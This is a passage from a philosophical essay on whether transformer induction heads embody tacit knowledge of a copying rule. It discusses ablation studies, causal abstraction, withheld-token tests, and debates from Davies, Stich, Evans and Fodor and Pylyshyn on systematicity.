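| Top 1% of induction heads disabled | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Only the matching pattern blocked in those heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| 1% of heads disabled at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads disabled | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 3% of heads disabled at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, 1 per cent is only about ten heads. Blocking the pattern did nearly as much harm as disabling the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did slightly more. The harm therefore seems to come from losing the matching step.

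*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that induction heads are what matters in such tasks. The study compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples illustrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads of each kind hardly overlapped. But function vector heads had higher matching scores than about 90 per cent of heads, so disabling many induction heads will probably disable some function vector heads too.

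They therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Olsson and colleagues, however, measure how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

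This weakens the claim that induction heads explain how models learn from examples. It has little bearing on whether they explain copying, because labelling "X H X H" as "Foo" is a different task from completing "cat sat ... cat". The most direct evidence from removing heads is still Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens without its token heads. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* provides further evidence. Large models still did well on sentences like the one about Mary and John without their 50 strongest induction heads. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names, removing those heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. The circuit apparently matters most when models can't use what they have learned about particular words.

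Yin and Steinhardt also looked at models saved during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high matching scores at first, which then declined. They found no head that changed in the other direction. A head can belong to the copying circuit for a while and then leave it, so anyone who attributes tacit knowledge to a model has to specify the stage of training.

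None of these results separates the three theories, because disabling a head removes every rule in it. Even a head that held a list of pair rules would lose them all at once, just as List would fall silent if someone removed its whole memory. Removing heads one by one doesn't help much either. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly as they removed heads, which suggests that copying is spread over nearly all heads. But the total would fall the same way whether each removal weakened copying slightly for every token or stopped it altogether for a few. A useful test would damage part of a head and record the effect on each token.

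### Copying tokens that training never repeated

Testing the model on tokens it has never practised copying should distinguish the general rule from the token rules more directly. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that large transformers fail to copy unseen symbols, which seems to support the token rules. But they also prove a result more favourable to transformers for tasks where the answer isn't itself an unseen symbol.

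The simplest of these tasks is to determine whether two symbols are the same. The training data contain strings such as "AA", labelled +1, and "AB", labelled −1. The test uses symbols that never occurred in training. A sufficiently wide transformer classifies the test strings correctly if it has enough training examples and no symbol occurs in too many of them. A fully connected network, which has no attention, fails however many examples it gets. In the proof, only the last layer is trained, and the attention weights stay at their random starting values. The comparison needs little training because a symbol's vector matches itself even if the symbol never occurred in training.

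So the matching step can be general when the copying step is not, because matching only requires the model to recognise that a symbol has recurred, while copying a new symbol requires it to produce one it has never had to produce. Singh and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Their model succeeded with handwritten characters that were not in its training data, but these served as A, which the circuit only has to match. All five labels, which served as B, did occur in training. However, images of characters resemble one another, so a new character was probably less novel to the model than a new random vector would be.

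The head in Bietti and colleagues' study attended mainly to whatever followed a fixed set of triggers. It isn't a fair test of how a head treats new tokens, because copying after any other token would usually have been a mistake in their texts. Training taught the head not to copy after those other tokens, so they weren't new to it.

*Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (2022) tested copying with new words. The language model T5 learned to copy or reverse sequences in one vocabulary and could then do so in another. The paper allows two interpretations: T5 may have learned an abstract rule, or its success may show that associative learning can do without one. On Davies's account, both could be true, since many associations can together form a single cause. The experiment provides less evidence about the copying circuit, because the paper suggests that T5 moves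 its attention along the input by one position at each step, which requires no matching of tokens. Ordinary words had also appeared many times in T5's training before it learned this task.

*Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested models on tokens they had never seen. Its tasks were about parts of speech, not copying, but they too required the model to rely on the structure of the text in front of it. Models that had acquired this ability could lose it later in training, and it broke down on unseen tokens. Repeatedly resetting some of the weights for a limited period made the model temporarily forget what it had learned about particular tokens, and models trained this way could handle random unseen tokens. Presumably a rule tied to one token's vector is of little use if that vector keeps changing, so training favours a rule that works for any vector. If the same happened with copying, these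 resets would be a way to make a network learn the general rule.

A network may learn a list if nothing in its training favours a rule. In a variant of the 64-token experiment, the researchers drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. The model learned to copy in general with 1,000 different segments, and more slowly with 750. With fewer than 740, it failed to generalise within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise the segments if the pool was small. Missing tokens can't explain the failure, because a pool of 700 segments contains about 10,000 tokens, so nearly all of the 64 must have occurred many times. A model with token rules could have recombined them. The memorising model therefore did worse than the token theory predicts, and its attention also looked quite different.

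The calculation with random vectors suggests why new tokens only sometimes cause trouble. After the head has been trained equally on n tokens, a new token gets a score of about n/768 when the head attends to it, compared with about n/768 + 1 for a token it was trained on.

| Tokens practised | Score of a practised token | Score of an unpractised token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 12% |
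| 768 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 33.6 | 32.6 | 97% |

The head learns something close to a list with 100 tokens and a nearly uniform mechanism with 25,000, although each training step is of the same kind. So failure on new tokens in a small artificial vocabulary is a poor guide to how a large language model will handle them, and success in a large model doesn't show that small models learn the same way.

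None of these experiments trains a model on text in which some tokens never repeat within a sequence but otherwise occur normally. That would be the best test, because the model would learn ordinary embeddings for those tokens without ever being trained to copy them. Researchers could choose several thousand tokens and split the training text so that none of them occurs twice in the same sequence. After training, they could test each chosen token as A, paired with a B that did repeat in training, and then swap the roles. A circuit that uses token rules would fail both tests, while one that uses the general rule would pass both. A circuit that matches by a general rule but copies by a list would fail only when the chosen token is B.

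### Causal abstraction and an exchange of states

The mirror constraint has a formal counterpart in causal abstraction, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. One starts with an algorithm, such as "find the earlier A, then output what followed it", and identifies its variables. A mapping assigns each variable V to a part P of the network and specifies how to read V's value from the activity there. One then tests the mapping with interchange interventions, moving P's activity from a run on a source text into a run on a base text and making the same exchange in the algorithm. The two should agree:

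network(base, with P as on the source) = algorithm(base, with V as on the source)

If this holds for every choice of base and source, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report the share of cases in which the outputs agree. This is close to Davies's account, since both require that the ordinary outputs agree and that something inside the system plays the causal role the theory gives it.

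The ten-token circuit can serve as an example, with these texts:

base: start red cat sat on cat

source: start red dog seven on dog

Two states in the base run carry the identity of A: the mark "preceded by cat" at position 4 and the induction head's query at position 6. (A trained model has no slots, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the second head as reading a "previous token" subspace at B's position.) Suppose the researcher first changes only the mark, to "preceded by dog". The query for "cat" now matches nothing, so the head spreads its attention evenly over six positions. The probability of "sat" drops from more than 99.9 per cent to about 10 per cent, and "cat", which occurs twice, becomes the most probable token at about 52 per cent.

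Next, the researcher replaces the query as well. The query for "dog" matches the mark "preceded by dog", and position 4 again gets 0.967 of the attention. The token there is still "sat", so the circuit predicts "sat" with the same probability as before, even though both states came from a text in which "seven" followed "dog".

| Theory | What the exchange transfers | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
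| Pair rules | the instruction for "dog seven", because A has no state of its own | seven |
| Token rules | the matching axiom for "dog", leaving the copying axiom for "sat" in place | sat |
| General rule | the value "dog" for A, leaving the value "sat" for B in place | sat |

The circuit therefore isn't a set of pair rules. The exchange can't distinguish between the other two theories, because their algorithms have the same variables, the token to be matched and the token to be copied. The theories differ in how one variable leads to the next, which exchanging values doesn't change. Here the mirror constraint requires more than causal abstraction does. The two theories' predictions would differ only if C were a token that training had never repeated, in which case token rules would provide no match but the general rule would still give "sat".

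*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* exchanged weights instead of states. It shuffled the query-key matrices among the induction heads of GPT-2 and several larger models, so that each head matched with another head's matrix and copied with its own. The probability of the right token changed only mildly, but it fell considerably when the matrices came from heads outside the group. Matching and copying are therefore largely separate parts, as both the token rules and the general rule require. If a head's two halves had been specialised for the same particular pairs, the shuffle should have lowered the probability much more.

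### When the mapping does the work

These tests depend on a mapping between network and algorithm, and the mapping can be too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm. In their experiments, such mappings gave language models with random weights 100 per cent agreement with an algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John, even though the models couldn't do the task.

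The trick is possible because even a network with random weights tends to have different internal states for different texts. A complicated mapping can identify the input text from the state, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and translate the result back into a state that leads to the required output. Such a mapping could make the general copying rule fit a network that had only a list. The common cause would then be in the mapping and not in the network, much as the clerk in the speaker's head did what an articulated state should have done.

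In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) used much simpler tools to find a related problem. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is on", and listed all the candidate explanations. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from algorithms instead of circuits, they found that several algorithms could fit the same network and that one algorithm could fit it in different places. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network.

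Quine's challenge applies to interventions too. His two grammars agreed on every sentence, and two algorithms can agree on every text and every intervention if the researcher may choose a mapping to suit each. Researchers look inside the system for evidence that behaviour can't provide, but they get none if they can find any algorithm there.

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear mappings, which most researchers already use. The way attention heads work supports this restriction because, apart from a rescaling step, a head takes information from the running vector only by multiplying it by Q, K and V. A linear mapping can therefore find information that the head could use, while a complicated one may find information that is in the vector but that no head can use. Davies has a separate reason for such a restriction, which is that a syntactic property must determine what the state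 causes.

Linearity isn't enough to separate the token rules from the general rule, though. A linear mapping between vectors of 768 numbers is a 768 × 768 matrix, which by Barnfield and colleagues' formula can hold about 28,700 arbitrary associations. If a researcher fits the mapping to all the tokens, it may therefore contain a list of its own. The researcher can test for this by fitting the mapping on some tokens, then running the interchange interventions on others without changing it. A list in the mapping would have no entries for the new tokens, so if the interventions still succeed, the uniformity must come from the network.

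Even with both restrictions, a head will have more than one correct description. The identity matrix is the sum of many different sets of outer products, and no experiment will show which set is the real one. But all these sums are the same matrix, with the same effects on every token, and they imply the same grouping of copying cases by common cause. Their variety therefore doesn't prove, as a Quinean might claim, that nothing has been gained. By contrast, the two schools' grammars were different, because a boy could be using one and not the other. The token rules and the general rule also differ in this way, and tests on withheld tokens can detect the difference.

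## Whether the circuit's state has content and counts as knowledge

Gravity is a common cause of all a stone's falls, so a common cause can't be enough for tacit knowledge. Davies also requires that a system's input and output states register or represent something, and that the common causes match a pattern in what those states represent. The stone doesn't meet this requirement because its height at the start of a fall doesn't represent anything. Budding notes that Davies never explained in detail what it takes for a state to represent something, and she doesn't try to either. She appeals to the conventional meanings of words, which may work for sentences about the Eiffel Tower but gives the copying circuit the wrong subject matter.

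### What the circuit's states are about

When the circuit receives "cat", its state could represent cats, the word "cat", or only that a certain token is at a certain position. What counts as A recurring depends on which of these the state represents.

| First occurrence, then return | Same thing meant? | Same word? | Same token? | Does the copying rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa", then "couch" | yes | no | no | no |
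| "Cat", then "cat" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "John", then "John" for another man | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "w" from "waxwing", then "w" again | stands for nothing | not a word | yes | yes |

Only the token column matches the last column in every row. The copying rule therefore needs states that represent which token is present and which token came just before it, but not states about what the tokens refer to, such as cats. If we insisted that the inputs represent the conventional meanings of words, repetition in a string of random tokens would not be a pattern in what the inputs represent, and the circuit would fail Davies's condition in the case where its copying is easiest to study. The word heads of Feucht and colleagues follow a rule that does need richer contents, because their outputs carry a word's meaning from a Spanish prompt into a Chinese answer.

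Contents this thin were enough for Davies's own example, Syst. Its inputs represent letters and its outputs represent sounds, and its rule for initial b doesn't depend on the meaning of words such as "bat".

One reason to think that the circuit's states really do represent tokens is that they can be wrong. In the ten-token circuit, the previous-token head marks "start" at position 1 as its own predecessor, although nothing precedes it. This did no harm as long as "start" occurred only once. But take the text

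start red cat start

The correct output under the copying rule is "red". The query for "start" now matches two marks, the true one at position 2 and the false one at position 1, and each position gets about half the attention. The circuit gives "start" a probability of 49.5 per cent and "red" 47.8 per cent, so it makes a mistake. The natural explanation is that the circuit relied on a false record of what came before.

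The condition covers only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter what the states in between represent. This helps with copying, because in the pointer mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, no state has the content "preceded by cat". The inputs and outputs still represent the same things in both designs, so a circuit of either design can have the copying rule.

The condition is also easy to meet. The drum of a photocopier holds a pattern of electric charge that registers the light and dark areas of a page, and one mechanism turns every such pattern into a print. It seems to follow that the photocopier tacitly knows the rule "print dark where the page is dark". Stricter theories of representation may not exclude it. Budding refers her readers to two philosophers, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. Dretske starts from the information a state carries, and Millikan starts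 from the function that a state's history has given it. The circuit's marks would probably pass on either theory, since they carry information about the preceding token and training kept them because the induction head's use of them improved the predictions. But the charge on the drum also carries information, and the designers gave it a function. It's probably best to accept that the photocopier has tacit knowledge, and to recognize how little the word "knowledge" means here.

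### Beliefs and the states behind them

Whatever the circuit's states represent, few philosophers would call them beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave the name "subdoxastic" to states that help to cause a person's beliefs without being beliefs themselves. One of his examples is the stored information that lets speakers judge a sentence grammatical. Another comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth. Julesz showed each eye a grid of 100 by 100 cells filled with random black and white dots. The two grids were identical except that he had shifted one section sideways in one of them, and people saw that section standing in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must register the difference between the two images, but people are aware only of the depth. (The random dots removed every other cue to depth, just as random tokens remove the usual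 cues to the next word.)

Stich named two marks of belief that such states lack. One is access. People who believe something will normally say so when asked, if they are attentive and willing to answer and nothing blocks the process, as psychoanalysts think can happen with unconscious beliefs. Nobody assents in this way to the rules of their own grammar.

The other mark is that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous". With suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help a person infer almost any other. Stich needed this mark for a case that access doesn't clearly settle. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men found a photograph of a woman more attractive after retouching had enlarged her pupils, though they generally couldn't say what had changed. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked. Stich held that the question would have led them to form a new belief, and that the state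 influencing them until then was cut off from their beliefs.

Evans later drew much the same distinction. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes Wright's illustration of it. A rat that has fallen sick from a certain food will avoid it, and the rat's "belief" that the food is poisonous has no other effect. A person with this belief can avoid the food, but can also keep it away from the family, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or take enough to be too ill to keep an unwelcome promise. Evans wrote that tacit knowledge of a language, by contrast, is "inferentially insulated" from the speaker's other thoughts. He added that it makes no sense to suppose that a speaker has this knowledge but goes wrong by not thinking of the rule at the right moment.

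Evans also concluded that a person can have tacit knowledge of a rule without having the concepts a theorist uses to describe that knowledge. Believing that Paris is the capital of France requires some idea of what a capital is, but a speaker can tacitly know a rule about noun phrases without any concept of a noun phrase. Philosophers therefore call the content of such tacit knowledge nonconceptual.

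### The copying circuit compared with a belief

A chatbot may well be able to state the copying rule, because its training text probably included descriptions of induction heads. This isn't access in Stich's sense. A speaker who learned a grammar rule from a textbook can recite it, but the recitation comes from the textbook, not from the state that produces the speaker's sentences. One could check this by altering the circuit to copy the token *before* the earlier A. The chatbot's account of how it copies would presumably stay the same.

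Inferential isolation is harder to judge because the induction head adds its result to the running vector, where any later component can read it. Copying helps with quotations, program code and names, and in GPT-2 small, two induction heads help steer the model away from a repeated name. If being at the service of many projects meant being useful in many tasks, the circuit would easily meet that condition.

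But all these tasks use the circuit's output in a particular case, such as a higher score for "sat". The rule itself never serves as a premise. A reader who believes that the second half of a document repeats the first can predict the next word, but can also stop reading halfway, suspect a printer's error where the halves differ, or save paper by writing "repeat from the top". If an editor says that the second half is new, the reader gives up the belief and everything that depended on it. The matrices of an induction head take the model from "A B ... A" to B and contribute nothing to these other kinds of conclusions. A warning in the text that nothing will repeat can affect the head only by changing the running vectors that it reads, not its matrices. A large model may be able to do what the reader does, but it would have to use other states. In this respect the circuit resembles the rat,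 whose one reaction can be useful on many occasions.

Edited facts are an intermediate case. The model that Budding mentions, which placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the relocated Eiffel Tower, had connected the new fact with others, but the failures in MQuAKE show that models often don't make such connections. So the state behind a fact seems more integrated than the copying circuit and less integrated than a typical belief, which suggests that Stich's second mark comes in degrees.

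The circuit is also nonconceptual in Evans's sense. We describe it using the concepts of a token, of being earlier and of coming next, but the model doesn't need to have these concepts for the circuit to function. A two-layer model that does little except copy surely has no concept of a token.

Stich's label also doesn't fit the copying circuit in that small model. He defined subdoxastic states by their role in causing beliefs, and a two-layer model without MLPs has nothing that anyone would take for a belief, so the circuit is neither a belief nor a subdoxastic state. Davies's definition still applies to the circuit, because it is stated only in terms of transitions, their causes and what the inputs and outputs represent.

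### Two objections to hidden rules

Davies didn't claim that tacit states are beliefs. Budding cites Davies's 2015 encyclopaedia article on explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge, along with Evans, for the points that people are often unaware of these states and use them mostly in special circumstances, such as forming sentences. Some critics think that these concessions leave no justification for describing the states in terms of rules or contents.

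Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, philosophers in the tradition of Wittgenstein, hold that a rule is a standard. People who follow one can cite it to justify what they did, correct themselves by it and teach it to others. A hidden mechanism has none of these uses, and what it causes is neither correct nor incorrect. This seems right about the induction head. Training does apply a standard, but the standard is the token that actually came next, so a head that copied faithfully where the text didn't repeat would count as having made an error. Nothing in the model treats a failure to copy as a breach of the copying rule. Davies's definition survives this objection because it doesn't require the system to *follow* the rule in this sense. It requires one state to be a common cause of the transitions that the rule describes, which can be true of a system with no standards of its own.

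John Searle argued that an unconscious state can have content only if it could in principle become conscious. A thought presents its object in a particular way, so someone can want water without wanting H₂O, and Searle held that nothing about a process that could never be conscious determines how it presents its object. The induction head is open to this objection, because no fact about its matrices determines whether it represents the current token as "cat" or as a numbered entry in the vocabulary. But the copying rule doesn't need the distinction, since it covers the same transitions under both descriptions. On Davies's account, a content has to be definite enough to determine which transitions belong together, and token identity is definite enough for that. Searle could still refuse to call this content, but if he accepted that the false mark at position 1 explains the circuit's mistake,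 the disagreement would be only about the word "content".

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects to the word "knowledge", arguing that the state has no connection with reasons, justification or the subject's concepts, and that Davies's ways of choosing between rival theories don't supply one. Copying raises a further problem, because knowledge has to be true. An axiom such as "a denotes John" can be true of a language, but "predict B" is an instruction, and instructions are neither true nor false. If we turn it into the statement that B will follow A again, the statement is often false, as it was when the models in Olsson and colleagues' study predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" and the text had "Potter".

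### Lam's use of the notion and Budding's

Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, nonetheless applies the notion to explainable AI. He argues that each explanation researchers give of an AI system expresses a rule, and that the system has tacit knowledge of the rule if researchers can locate it inside the system. Methods such as LIME don't locate the rule. LIME varies an input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results, so its support for an explanation is only statistical. Lam concludes that only methods like those of Chris Olah, who looks for interpretable parts of a network, can establish tacit knowledge.

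The copying rule supports half of this. Applied to "cat sat ... cat", LIME would give the most weight to the earlier "cat" and "sat". It would give the same result for a machine with 2.5 billion pair rules, so it can establish only that the model's behavior conforms to the copying rule. Locating the copying in certain heads isn't sufficient either, since those heads could still contain a list of pair rules. A claim of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense also needs evidence about which cases succeed or fail together.

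Budding criticizes Lam for not showing that neural networks can have tacit knowledge at all. She starts instead with Davies's conditions and asks whether a transformer meets them. She keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because Davies and the AI literature use it, but she focuses on its role in causal explanation and leaves open whether a system that has it knows anything in a stronger sense. This is reasonable, and it makes her claim easier to test than one about what models "really" know.

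Budding also draws a less helpful distinction between epistemically and metaphysically tacit knowledge. Suppose a network has learned to make verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers need special tools to find the rule. Budding says the rule is epistemically tacit, because finding it takes work, but metaphysically explicit, because one can in principle describe what the structure encodes. Metaphysically tacit knowledge would be a structure that guides behaviour but that nobody could ever describe in terms of meaning. By this standard the copying rule is metaphysically explicit, since Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in a few sentences. So is the version of Syst built from fifteen devices, although it stores no rules. The distinction between a rule that a system stores and one that exists only in how its parts work is more useful, and it doesn't depend on how well researchers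 can describe the system.

### What a purely causal description leaves out

Although much of the ordinary meaning of "knowledge" has to be dropped, a description of causal structure alone wouldn't classify any output as a mistake. A complete causal description of the ten-token circuit would list its matrices and the vectors they act on. From it we could predict every output, including the 49.5 per cent for "start". To classify that output as a mistake, we also need a rule about tokens and a mark with the content "preceded by start" at a position with no token before it.

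Such a description would also miss what different models have in common. The vector for "cat" in GPT-2 is unrelated to the vector for "cat" in Llama, and SpiritLM has matching heads that work on units of speech. In all three models, a head matches a state standing for one token to a record of the same token, and the model then predicts whatever followed that token earlier.

The mirror constraint can't be applied without contents. Applying it means checking whether certain transitions share a cause, so we first have to specify which transitions. The rule groups "cat sat ... cat" with "dog seven ... dog" because in both cases the last token has occurred before, which is a fact about what the inputs represent. Without some such grouping, the electricity supply is as good a common cause as the induction head. Davies's criterion therefore requires content, though he could give up the word "knowledge"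 and lose little except some misleading associations.

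## What the criterion implies for the systematicity debate

Fodor and Pylyshyn based their best-known argument against connectionism on the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. "Systematicity" can mean that abilities occur together, as in this example, or that transitions have causes in common, as in Davies's criterion. A system can have the first kind without the second.

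### From paired abilities to structured thoughts

Let aRb be any thought in which one thing has a relation to another. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has four premises:

1. Abilities to think come in families. Anyone who can think aRb can also think bRa.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind's architecture should explain it.
3. The classical view explains it. The thoughts aRb and bRa have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build and use one of them has everything it needs for the other.
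4. A network whose representations have no parts doesn't explain it. One unit can stand for aRb and another for bRa, and nothing in the design prevents a network from having only the first unit.

They concluded that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that a network can at most implement a classical mind. They compared a mind without structured thoughts to a traveller who has learned a language from a phrase book. The traveller might know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, but no native speaker knows how to say only one of these.

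The first premise describes abilities, while the conclusion is about what produces them. The second and third premises connect the two by claiming that structured thoughts are the best explanation of the abilities. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, defended the argument against several early critics. But even if the explanation is correct, the abilities alone don't establish it, because a complete phrase book could produce the same abilities without structured thoughts.

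### Every pair without a common cause

Three tokens form six ordered pairs of different tokens. For each pair, the table lists what causes the right answer in a machine that uses pair rules, one that uses token rules, and one that uses the general rule.

| Text | Answer | Pair rules | Token rules | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat sat ... cat | sat | entry 1 | match "cat", copy "sat" | copying rule |
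| sat cat ... sat | cat | entry 2 | match "sat", copy "cat" | copying rule |
| cat dog ... cat | dog | entry 3 | match "cat", copy "dog" | copying rule |
| dog cat ... dog | cat | entry 4 | match "dog", copy "cat" | copying rule |
| sat dog ... sat | dog | entry 5 | match "sat", copy "dog" | copying rule |
| dog sat ... dog | sat | entry 6 | match "dog", copy "sat" | copying rule |

The machine with pair rules can complete every pair and its reverse, so its abilities are fully systematic, but no entry helps to cause more than one answer. If someone deletes entry 2, the machine will still complete "cat sat ... cat" but fail on "sat cat ... sat". It satisfies the first premise only because somebody happened to write all six entries, and the second premise excludes that kind of accident.

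A model can also have a common cause but lack some of the abilities. In the model with unused tokens, the head copies every token perfectly, but the model's output doesn't distinguish the unused tokens from one another.

### What one copying circuit explains

A circuit that works by the general rule explains why a model that can complete "A B ... A" can also complete "B A ... B". The same matching step finds the position after the earlier "cat" in "cat sat ... cat" and after the earlier "sat" in "sat cat ... sat". The same copying step then returns the word at that position, so the reversed pair needs no additional mechanism.

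Token rules give no reason to expect that a circuit that can complete "cat sat ... cat" can also complete "sat cat ... sat". In the table, "cat sat" and "sat cat" share no token rule, so a circuit could lose its matching rule for "cat" and still complete "sat cat ... sat". Causal systematicity is always relative to some pattern. Token rules are far more systematic than a phrase book that lists each pair separately, but only for pairs that share a first or second token, not for a pair and its reverse.

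Token rules do connect the pairs, but less directly. A circuit that can complete "cat sat", "sat dog" and "dog cat" must have all six token rules, so it can also complete the three reversed pairs. Although being able to complete one pair doesn't guarantee that a circuit can complete its reverse, a circuit that can complete a suitable set of pairs can complete all their reverses.

In a classical system, the thoughts aRb and bRa share more than this, because the same symbol for a occurs in both. In the copying circuit, the token's embedding plays the same role. The embedding of "cat" supplies the query when "cat" comes first and the material to copy when "cat" comes second, so damaging it would affect both texts. But a shared symbol isn't enough unless the circuit can use it in both positions.

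Boix-Adserà and colleagues' results suggest how a copying circuit can fail to be systematic. Their transformers could learn to recognise that a new symbol had recurred, but large ones failed to produce a new symbol as the answer. If a copying circuit has the same ability and the same limitation, and "zop" is a token that never appeared in training, the circuit will complete "zop sat ... zop" with "sat" but won't complete "sat zop ... sat" with "zop". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that nobody had a mind with one of two such paired abilities but not the other. The circuit explains paired abilities only for tokens on which both of its steps act uniformly.

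### Davies's argument for a language of thought

Davies had his own argument for structured thoughts, which he gave in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991). It begins with the inferences people make instead of the thoughts they are able to have:

1. Thoughts consist of concepts, and having a concept involves making certain inferences because of their form. For example, someone with the concept of a widower will go from "Ben is a widower" to "Ben was once married", and will do the same for Tom or anyone else.
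2. These inferences have a common cause, so they are causally systematic.
3. Transitions can be causally systematic only if their input states share a syntactic property.
4. The inner states behind all thoughts about widowers therefore share such a property, and so do the states behind thoughts that share any other concept. States with this structure are sentences in a language of thought.

Davies then argued that connectionism is opposed to a language of thought. If both arguments are right, connectionism is in tension with our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers. Someone sure that the brain is a connectionist network might have to conclude that people don't have thoughts in the ordinary sense.

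The copying circuit bears on the third premise. It is a network whose transitions can have a common cause, and its inputs share a physical property, the agreement between the last token and an earlier mark, as the premise predicts. The circuit also weakens Davies's case that the two sides are opposed, since ordinary training can produce a network that meets the condition. It has no bearing on the first premise, because completing "cat sat ... cat" doesn't require any concepts.

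But the shared property is a relation that texts can have without any token in common, so the step to the conclusion is less simple than it looks. Transitions can be causally systematic even if their inputs don't all contain the same symbol, such as one for widowers. This partly supports Schröder's complaint that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to lead to a language of thought.

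Davies's argument still leads to states with parts, because an input state that matches in this way must have at least two parts that the mechanism can compare. But the argument must rely more on its first premise, about concepts, to show that these parts work like words.

### Mere implementation

A classicist can welcome the copying circuit. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a network can implement a classical architecture, and that connectionists don't deny this. *Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematic thought, it isn't an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematic thought by implementing a language of thought, it is no alternative to the classical view. By this reasoning, the copying circuit that interpretability researchers found is a classical rule implemented in a network.

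Connectionists such as Smolensky tried to avoid both horns of the dilemma. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, they claimed that their models could have symbols that combine, and processes sensitive to how the symbols combine, without being classical. A more modest reply for the copying circuit is that it does not merely implement a classical rule. A lower-level description is mere implementation if the higher-level theory can leave out its details. Fodor and Pylyshyn locate the cognitive level wherever a system's states represent something, which includes the circuit's token vectors, and the similarity of those vectors affects what the circuit predicts. When "cat" and "dog" had similar vectors, for example, some of the attention went to the token that had followed the wrong animal. A classical rule that tests whether two symbols are the same does not allow for partial matches.

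The classical description is therefore an approximation of how the circuit works, and its errors belong to the cognitive level. The approximation is very good on random tokens, so classicists lose little by using it there. It's worse on ordinary prose, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Aunt" partly by searching for names of aunts.

The word "merely" also understates the importance of the lower level. The classical rule doesn't explain why a circuit should match a new symbol but fail to copy it. The explanation is in the vectors and how training changes them. Even if the classicist is right that the circuit has a rule's causal structure, we need the theory of the network to know how far the rule extends.

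### No guarantee

In 1990, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that connectionists had to do more than show that a network *can* have systematic abilities. If it is a law that minds have them, a theory of the mind's architecture has to explain why. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes a long dispute over whether any of the connectionist models of those years met this challenge.

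The copying circuit doesn't meet it by itself, because the circuit comes from training, and different training can produce something else, such as the memorised segments in the 64-token experiment.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that the classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematic abilities either. A classical machine could build sentences from a subject, a verb and an object, with "John" as its only subject and "the girl" as its only object. Its sentences would have parts and its processes would respond to those parts, but it couldn't produce "the girl loves John". To exclude this machine, a classicist has to assume that the same phrases can fill both places. That assumption is separate from the claim that thoughts have parts, just as a connectionist's assumptions about training are separate from the claim that the mind is a network. Aizawa concluded that neither side explains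 systematicity by the strict standard.

Aizawa's reply seems right, and it means that the useful question to ask a connectionist is how much one has to assume about training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) provide some evidence on this. They trained networks to continue a pattern from a single example. The correct continuation of "cat sat cat dog seven" is "dog", because the first three words follow the pattern ABA. For "cat sat sat dog seven", where they follow ABB, it is "seven".

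In some training sets, half of the tokens appeared only in the A role and the other half only in the B role. The test reversed the roles. This comes close to teaching someone "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object, then testing them with the two swapped. Transformers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the reversed test, but those with a much larger vocabulary passed it.

The calculation with random vectors gives a possible reason. With running vectors of 768 numbers, as in Li and Webb's transformers, a copying matrix trained on 50 tokens would give a token it wasn't trained on about 6 per cent of the score of one it was. With 5,000 tokens, as in a vocabulary of 10,000 split into two roles, this would rise to 87 per cent. The calculation describes one matrix and their models had twelve layers, so the comparison is only suggestive. But in both cases, training on many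 other tokens makes up for a token never having appeared in a role during training.

Li and Webb also looked for a common cause, using what amounts to a version of Davies's revision test. They averaged the network's state at the third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and added the difference to the state at that position in a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires. Averaging removes most token-specific information, so a high flip rate means that one change switches the rule for all tokens.

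| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
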